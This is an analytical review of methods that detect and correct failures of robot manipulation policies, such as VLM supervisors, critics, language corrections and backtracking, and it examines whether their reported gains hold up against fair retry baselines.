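In peg insertion, a supervisor can keep the robot's skills and change their targets. *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (Shirasaka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses an arm with a soft wrist that has three springs. The wrist bends if the peg hits the board, so the robot can safely try again. The robot's skills are programmed movements, not a learned policy. It lowers the peg to the board, slides it until the tip reaches the edge of the hole, straightens it and pushes it in.

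After each of the last three movements, a program compares the arm's position with its goal. After the first two of these, another program also finds the coloured peg and hole in the camera image. It may report that the peg is tilted to the left or that the goal was too far to one side. Once the peg is in the hole, the camera can no longer see it properly, so GPT-4o compares the image with one of a successful insertion.

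GPT-4o combines these results to judge whether the movement succeeded. If it failed, the model explains what happened and why, and suggests a change such as a shift of a few millimetres. A second query turns the suggestion into a list of skills with new goal positions.

The researchers varied the position of the hole by up to 20 millimetres, the angle of the peg by up to five degrees and the friction by a factor of up to five. Each simulated condition had 30 trials with a round peg:

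| What varied | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Friction | 43% | 100% |
| Hole position and peg angle | 57% | 90% |
| All three | 47% | 83% |

With all three varied, successes rose from 14 to 25 out of 30, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The method also inserted square pegs in 80% of trials and rectangular ones in 67%, but the researchers did not test those shapes without recovery.

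The version without recovery ran each movement only once, while the version with recovery could keep trying until ten recovery attempts in a row had failed. The comparison therefore does not show how much GPT-4o's corrections helped beyond repetition alone. GPT-4o almost always selected the movement that had just failed. After a failed attempt to straighten the peg, for instance, it went back to finding the hole in only 9.5% of cases. Any benefit of its advice must therefore have come mainly from the new goal positions, and the image program had often already reported the direction of the goal's error. It would have been informative to compare GPT-4o with a simple rule that used this direction to correct the goal by a fixed distance.

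The check sometimes caused further failures by accepting a peg that was still slightly out of line. The robot then pressed the peg against the edge of the hole, which compressed the wrist to its limit, and eventually ran out of attempts. A real robot inserted the peg in 34 of 35 trials, but it was not tested without recovery for comparison. In the one failure, Shirasaka and colleagues found that GPT-4o had suggested too large a change.

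### A choice among predicted futures

A supervisor can also act before a mistake happens. Policies with an element of chance can propose several movements for the same scene. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, use a VLM to choose between such candidates:

1. The policy generates 100 possible movements from the current camera images.
2. A program keeps five that differ clearly from each other.
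3. A video model predicts what the scene would look like after each one.
4. The VLM, called the critic, compares the five final images in pairs and decides which shows more progress. The movement that wins the most comparisons is the choice.
5. The robot carries out the first 16 actions of that movement, and the process starts again.

The critic needs training because the images may differ by only a millimetre at the gripper. Gemini 3 picked the better of two images from simulated tasks 54.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on two kinds of image pairs. In the first, both images come from a successful run, and the later one is better. In the second, a successful run and a failed run start from the same scene, and the image from the successful run is better. The trained critic was right 93.6% of the time, and 74.0% of the time on types of task absent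 from its training.

On a real arm, the researchers tested 50 trials per task with a Diffusion Policy:

| Task | Policy alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Pick up a Lego brick | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Put the brick in a bowl | 6 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Push a bowl onto a mat (overlap, from 0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The reported average gain of 11% is the mean of the first three differences in percentage points. Total successes rose from 40 to 56 out of 150, which is borderline statistically significant. A critic trained only on successful runs succeeded 12 and 6 times on the two Lego tasks, almost the same as the policy alone. It had the same candidates and predicted videos, so these do not seem to help unless the critic has also learned from failures.

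On 18 simulated tasks, average success rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. Twelve tasks improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The success rate for closing a toaster oven rose from 36% to 62%, but the rate for moving an object from a sink to a counter fell from 89% to 76%. Success fell on four of the five tasks the policy was already best at, as the gain formula would predict for a critic that sometimes rejects a good movement.

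The simulation favoured the critic because the simulator itself produced the images of each candidate's outcome, which avoided errors from a video model. On the real arm, the video model sometimes showed the gripper holding a brick that the real gripper then missed. The critic may also have been tested in simulation on scenes it had trained on, since the policy's reported success rates match those of the runs from which Sudhakar and colleagues built the training data.

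### Extra words in the instruction

Two methods from 2026 share the name *VLA-Corrector*. The July method, by Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), corrects the robot without using words. A small network predicts how the image features should change as the robot moves. If the actual change keeps differing from the prediction, the system discards the rest of the planned movement and steers the next plan back on course.

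*VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) corrects a frozen π0.5 by adding to its instruction. Its supervisor is a small recurrent network, rather than a VLM, that processes recent images, joint positions and actions in order. In about half a millisecond, it estimates the risk of failure and the stage of the task, such as grasping or placing. It learned to estimate both from labels produced by a rule-based program that had access to the exact positions of objects in a simulator.

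If the risk stays high for four checks in a row, the system discards the planned actions. It then adds "Immediate recovery:" to the policy's instruction, followed by a direction suited to the stage, or a general one if the stage is unclear. The policy follows this longer instruction for up to 100 actions, and then the system restores the original.

The tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks, with 1,000 episodes for each condition:

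| Disturbance | π0.5 alone | Small network and prompts | Exact positions and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Noise in the actions | 85.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Object moved | 78.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Goal moved | 77.6% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| All three | 70.7% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The paper's main result for standard LIBERO, a rise from about 71% to 80.2%, applies only to the last row. The average gain over all five conditions is 5.7 points. Interventions did no measurable harm in undisturbed episodes, which is valuable with a policy that already succeeds 94% of the time. Exact object positions added little, so detection was probably not the main limit.

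On a real arm, with the target object moved during each trial, success rose from 82.5% to 88.3%. That is seven more successes in 120 trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

The wording of the new instruction may not have caused the gains in simulation. During a recovery, the policy also makes a fresh plan, updates it after every three actions instead of five, and gets extra time. Song and colleagues did not test these changes with the original instruction. Another reason to doubt that the wording helped is that Park and colleagues found that frozen policies did nearly as well after a correction with the opposite meaning as after an accurate one.

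### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Most of these comparisons gave the corrected robot more time or more attempts than the robot without a supervisor:

| Method | Gain in points | Equal time? | Equal attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FailSafe* | 4.0 to 22.6 | Not stated; average runs took 4 to 9 seconds longer | One run each, but with added movements |
| *FLARE*, simulation | 11.8 | Not stated | No, a reset leads to another attempt |
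| *Recova*, recovery skills on real robots | 10.0 | Not stated | No, a recovery leads to another attempt |
| Soft wrist, simulation | About 37 | No | No, one pass against repeated recoveries |
| VLM critic | 11 real, 5.9 simulated | Equal number of steps, but long pauses | Yes |
| *VLA-Corrector*, September | 5.7 on average | No, up to 100 extra actions per intervention | No |

During *Recova*'s data collection, the three-minute time limit restarted for each attempt after a recovery. If the final tests used the same rule, the recovery skills also gave the robot more time.

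The comparison for the VLM critic is the fairest in terms of attempts, because the critic only chooses among movements that the policy might have made anyway. But the robot waits about 26 seconds for each choice, even with eight data-centre chips, and then moves for less than two seconds. A policy that used the waiting time for more attempts might do better.

None of the studies in the table tested a plain second attempt under the same conditions. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed studies of correction during a run and found none that included this control.

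On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, *VLA-Corrector* (July) raised the success rate of π0.5 from 65.4% to 73.1%. Pan and colleagues also let the uncorrected policy replan after 30 actions instead of 50, which took the same average time per step as their method. That change alone raised success to 69.4%, so about half of the original gain remained against this fairer baseline.

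## Controlled comparisons of a correction with a plain second attempt

Many of the trials so far gave the corrected robot extra attempts. If a policy completes a task half the time by chance, about half of its failed runs will succeed on a second try, even if the corrections have no effect.

Learned policies can produce different outcomes from the same starting scene because many of them choose their movements partly at random. Sheng and colleagues ran π0.5 three times from each starting scene on four simulated tasks, and the outcomes differed in 39% to 60% of the scenes, depending on the task. When the robot failed at one of these tasks, hitting a block with a hammer, simply running the episode again succeeded 43.2% of the time.

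Researchers can measure this effect with a retry control, in which they rerun the failed episodes from the same scenes with fresh randomness but no correction, allowing as many attempts and as much time as the corrected runs get. If the supervisor can also interrupt runs that are going well, researchers need to rerun the successful episodes too, since some will fail by chance the second time.

Plain retries can account for much of the improvement from a correction method. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) allowed a robot up to five attempts, moving the arm back to its starting pose after each failure but leaving the objects where they were. On six simulated tasks, the success rate was 47.0% with one attempt, 59.1% with plain retries, and 63.4% with a method that adjusts the policy's weights after each failure and adds small random movements. On a second set of tasks, the figures were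 52.2%, 64.9% and 70.9%. Plain retries produced about 70% of the total gain.

### Corrections in words

Park and colleagues used a retry control to test whether frozen policies can use corrections written in words. They ran five VLAs on four simulated tasks with a WidowX arm, such as putting a spoon on a towel, and collected the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched a video of each failure, read a timeline of the robot's movements from the simulator, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers then reran each failed episode from its original starting scene in three ways:

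- **Retry:** the original instruction with a new seed, the number that fixes the policy's random choices
- **Accurate correction:** the correction added to the instruction, with the original seed
- **Reversed correction:** the same, but with every direction, object part and timing cue turned into its opposite

For example, advice to move right towards the spoon's handle before closing the gripper became advice to move left towards the spoon's bowl after opening it. A policy that used the advice should do best with the accurate version and worst with the reversed one. The table gives the share of failed episodes that succeeded when rerun:

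| Policy | Failed episodes | Retry | Accurate correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| These three together | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| InstructVLA and LangForce | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The retry did best with every policy. Its lead over the accurate correction is larger than chance would explain for each of the three general VLAs in the upper rows. The accurate correction did not clearly beat its reverse with any policy. InstructVLA and LangForce, whose developers designed them to follow instructions more closely, benefited no more than the others.

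Most of the corrections that the researchers checked had identified the real cause, and the robot could have carried out all of them, so bad advice is not the main explanation. The corrections also did not come too late. They did no better in the 40% to 47% of failures where the critical part of the episode began at the first step.

The different seeds are a more serious concern. The corrected runs kept the original seed so that the advice would apply to the behaviour that had failed, whereas the retry used a new one. In an appendix, Park and colleagues therefore gave all three groups the same new seed. Across the 684 failures of all five policies, the retry recovered 20.9%, the accurate correction 10.8% and the reversed correction 10.5%. The corrected run now differed from the retry only in the added sentence, which roughly halved the chance of success.

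The researchers also tested a sentence that only told the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. With this sentence and the original seed, 19.7% of the failed attempts succeeded when repeated, almost as many as with a plain retry. The sentence contained no information about the failure, so it probably helped by slightly changing the policy's movements, much as a new seed does. Without the retry control, it would have looked like a useful correction.

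All these reruns began from an untouched scene. A real robot usually has to continue from the scene its failure left, so 28.2% is not an estimate of how often a retry would work in practice. The comparison between the groups is still fair because every group started with the same advantage.

### Advice during the task

Park and colleagues also tested advice given while the robot was working. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL analysed the scene every eight steps. In one version it wrote a correction only when it detected a failure, and in the other it described the next movement every time. Every episode could last up to 240 steps, so the policy without advice had just as long to try again.

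| Policies | No advice | Corrections after a detected failure | Constant guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 69.4% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| InstructVLA and LangForce | 62.8% | 61.5% | 45.8% |

Occasional corrections lowered the general VLAs' success by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance, while constant guidance lowered it by 12.9 points, a drop that chance does not explain. Only π0 did slightly better with occasional corrections, by 2.1 points, which could also be chance. The researchers did not check the live advice for accuracy, and Qwen3-VL was a mediocre judge of failures in FailBench, so wrong advice may have caused some of the harm. But the reruns suggest that accurate advice would not have helped these policies much either.

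All the tests used one simulated arm on short tasks, and the results apply only to advice added to a policy's instruction. A planner that receives an explanation and then chooses a different skill, as in REFLECT, does not depend on the policy's ability to use the explanation.

### Training policies to follow the advice

Robot datasets usually attach one instruction to a whole demonstration, even as the robot moves from reaching to grasping to carrying. A policy trained on this data can learn to use language only to identify the task. Park and colleagues suspected that this was why corrections failed, and tested the idea by changing the training text.

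The researchers started from BridgeData V2, in which others had already labelled the robot's movement at each moment. They used GPT-5.4-mini to turn these labels into 272,662 sentences describing how the robot moves in each part of a demonstration. They then trained each of the five VLAs twice on the same demonstrations, once with these sentences and once with only the original instructions.

One test of whether the policies followed directions compared the arm's path after a correction with its path after the reversed correction. For example, the arm should end up further left after "move left" than after "move right". The paths differed as expected in 84.4% of episodes for the policies trained with the new sentences, 52.7% for those trained without them, and 53.5% for the original published policies. Guessing would give about 50%.

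Success did not reliably follow:

| Training text | Retry | Accurate correction | Reversed correction | Effect of constant live guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | −13.1 points |
| With movement sentences | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% | −2.0 points |

The new training removed most of the harm from corrections, but the retry still recovered slightly more failures. Accurate corrections beat the retry with only one of the five policies, InternVLA-M1 (21.0% to 16.5%), and that difference could be due to chance.

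One reason may be that the robot seldom needs advice on these tasks, because the scene usually makes the task obvious and another attempt often works. The robot can also move in the right direction and still fail if it moves too far or at the wrong time. In half of the episodes, the arm's paths after the two opposite corrections differed by less than 1.74 centimetres in the stated direction.

Park and colleagues therefore built three tasks in which the instruction contains a condition that the robot cannot see. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction names the open side. Every policy that completed this task did so by passing over the barrier. In the others, the robot had to grasp a particular end of the carrot or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel, and the policies chose correctly about as often as they would have by guessing. They had learned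 some words for movement but not how to follow advice in general, probably because of their training sentences. About 84% of these sentences contained a direction such as "left" or "down", but a side to approach from, a coloured end, and a near or far half each appeared in fewer than 0.3%.

### One human sentence turned into a movement

A correction can avoid the policy's poor grasp of language if a program converts it into movement first. Kwon and colleagues did this with sentences written by people. To find out which failures a sentence could fix, they ran two VLAs on 90 simulated household tasks outside the policies' training data. One annotator sorted the instructions that led to failures into four modes:

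| Failure mode | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | 47% | 50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row |
| Wrong object | 25% | 22% | Takes the can when asked for the milk |
| Wrong amount of movement | 23% | 22% | Closes the gripper a few centimetres too high |
| Abandoned later step | 5% | 7% | Completes the first part and does not continue |

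The method corrects only how much the robot moves, when its target and plan are already right. GPT-5 mini converts the person's sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window. During that window, a program adds a push to the frozen policy's actions, which builds up gradually and then fades out. "More" means 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. Afterwards the policy continues alone, and the same correction is reused in every later run of the task.

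On the 40 simulated tasks in the policy's training data, recovering 65 of 139 failures raised success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the 90 other tasks, corrected reruns recovered 33 of 328 failures, raising success from 27.1% to 34.4%.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a plain retry, so it is unknown how many of the 98 recoveries would have happened without the correction. GPT-5 mini's own corrections recovered none of these failures in up to ten attempts, which suggests that a plain retry would seldom succeed. But a badly chosen push can ruin an attempt that would otherwise have worked, so this result is a poor substitute for testing plain retries.

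The microwave task from the theory section shows why a correction needs to be compared with a plain second attempt. The correction turned 5 of 9 failures into successes, but also turned 8 of 41 successes into failures. If every run had the same 82% chance of success, rerunning all 50 without correction would be expected to produce about seven changes in each direction. The correction may therefore have had almost no effect.

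The trials on a real arm are much better evidence. The researchers moved the robot's base, which made π0.5 miss its grasps. They then ran each condition 30 times with and without a correction:

| Task after the base moved | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, first condition with the original object | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, second condition with the original object | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
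| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The robot applied the correction from the start of a trial rather than after a failure, so extra attempts cannot explain the gain. The failures also repeated, which is when a retry is least useful. However, moving the base probably shifted every grasp by a similar amount. Ordinary recalibration might have fixed that too, but the researchers did not test a constant offset. In the last two tasks, the policy completed at most one step, and a small adjustment could not supply the rest of the plan.

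### Going back without an explanation

Even without knowing what went wrong, a robot can also change its situation before trying again. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) trained a small network to estimate the risk of failure from a frozen VLA's internal features. When the risk is high, a program moves the arm back along its recent path, typically for 50 to 150 steps. It also reverses the gripper's commands, so going back past a grasp opens the gripper. The same VLA then resumes the task.

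The main test used ten long simulated tasks, with 2,500 episodes per policy in each condition:

| Policy | Alone | With backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Extra time does not explain these gains, because both groups had twice the usual time limit and the backward movement counted towards it. Doubling the limit alone raised the success rates of the unassisted policies by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so comparing against unassisted policies under the usual limit would have overstated the benefit of backtracking.

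The experiment does not show why the next attempt goes better, since the arm returns only approximately to its old position, the scene may have changed, and the policy draws new random movements. Landeg and Tambe also did not test backtracking at random moments, so it is unclear how much the risk estimate matters. Still, the result is a useful baseline for supervisors that explain failures, which should do better than a program that only reverses the arm.

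Backtracking helped less on three sets of shorter tasks. The policies already succeeded in 85% to 99% of those episodes, and the success rate fell slightly in three of the nine combinations of policy and task set. On one set, π0.5 failed so rarely that spoiling 1% of its successes would cancel the benefit of repairing every failure. On the long tasks, backtracking with a lower alarm threshold and longer reversals reduced π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points.

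All of this took place in simulation, and reversing the arm does not put a displaced object back. The system in *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the objects too. It predicts how the policy would have continued from an earlier, normal moment, then restores only the objects that matter for that continuation. On a real arm, with something changing partway through each trial, the unassisted policy succeeded 21 times out of 100 and the assisted policy 90. The comparison did not include a retry. Sheng and colleagues report that a simpler version, which used the simulator to reset the arm and objects to an earlier moment, came within about a point of the full method over 270 episodes. Restoring the scene therefore seems to matter more than how the system chooses what to restore.

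### Which recoveries policies manage by themselves

Whether a retry is enough depends on what the failure did to the scene. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected 2,178 situations in which policies had failed during simulated tasks, and restarted six policies from them. The researchers sorted the situations into four levels with the help of a VLM. The last column is a simple average over the six policies and four sets of tasks:

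| Level | What the robot has to do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action, for example grasp again at an object that has not moved | 33% |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has shifted but is still usable | 22% |
| 3 | Restore the object first, for example by setting it upright | 14% |
| 4 | Clear away something else that now blocks the task | 3% |

Some of the figures may be wrong. Two of the policies, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, have identical non-zero results in six of the 16 combinations of level and task set, which looks like a copying error. The overall decline is too steep for this to matter much, and no policy ever succeeded at level 4 on the longest set of tasks.

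At the higher levels, the policies often repeated the original action. In one case, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The robot should have moved the bowl, but it kept reaching for the bottle and hit the bowl again, which made the scene worse. A correction could improve most on a retry in failures like these, and FLARE uses a reset skill for the same kind of case. The benchmark does not test that advantage because the policies received no corrections.

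Training on 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery raised average recovery only slightly, from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Success on the ordinary tasks barely changed, going from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. The demonstrations started after a failure, so they may not have taught the policies to detect their own mistakes in time. Giving the policies earlier images of the scene raised recovery about as much for OpenVLA-OFT, to 26.8%, perhaps because they could compare the current scene with earlier ones.

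### Corrections sent as actions

A supervisor can avoid the language bottleneck described by Park and colleagues by outputting a corrective motion, as FailSafe does, or starting a separate skill instead of sending words to the policy. This does not show that the correction is better than another attempt. Two studies have compared learned action corrections with simpler responses.

Sheng and colleagues trained a very small network to take over from a frozen π0.5 for 40 steps when progress stalled. The network reads only the arm's joint angles, with no camera image and no VLM. It learned from rescues by a motion planner that knew the exact state of the simulator. The researchers then compared it with a script that moves the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier. On the hammer task, where π0.5 succeeded in about 54% of episodes, the results were:

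| Response | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Learned correction when the arm stalls | +13.5 points |
| Scripted return when the arm stalls | +14.9 points |
| Scripted return at a fixed time | +15.3 points |
| Pause, or one fixed movement | Less than 2 points |

The learned correction rescued 63.5% of the failed episodes, compared with 43.2% for a plain rerun. About two-thirds of those rescues would therefore have happened with a rerun alone, but the 20-point difference is well beyond chance. The correction did not beat the scripted return, which needs no training or diagnosis. On the other three tasks, neither response produced a detectable gain.

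A full restart might have done at least as well on the hammer task. If a robot could recognise every failure at the end and reset the scene, one plain rerun would repair 43.2% of the 46% of episodes that failed, raising the success rate by about 20 percentage points. Few real robots can do either reliably, and a restart takes longer than a brief correction.

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a better reason to expect a learned correction to work. On one set of simulated tasks, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the situations in which they had failed, while the best of the other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of them. Choosing the best policy after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, but many of the failures were clearly repairable. On another set of tasks, the researchers trained a corrector on such recoveries by other policies and let it control the arm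 for 30 steps before returning control to π0.5.

They tested it on 200 failed situations, five times each. A VLM with four billion parameters, fine-tuned to recognise failures, triggered the response in some of the tests:

| Response | Without the VLM | Triggered by the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 simply continues | 64.4% | – |
| Go back 30 steps and continue | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Learned correction for 30 steps | 71.2% | 75.5% |

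The learned correction again did better than continuing without help, but no better than returning to an earlier state. Returning had an unfair advantage because the simulator apparently restored the objects as well as the arm. A real robot would have to move the objects back itself, whereas the learned correction would not require this. The small differences between the two responses therefore do not show which would work better outside a simulator.

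In both studies, a specially trained network produced the corrective motion. The VLM in the second study only decided when to intervene. No published study appears to compare a motion or recovery skill chosen by a VLM with a plain retry given the same number of attempts and the same amount of time.
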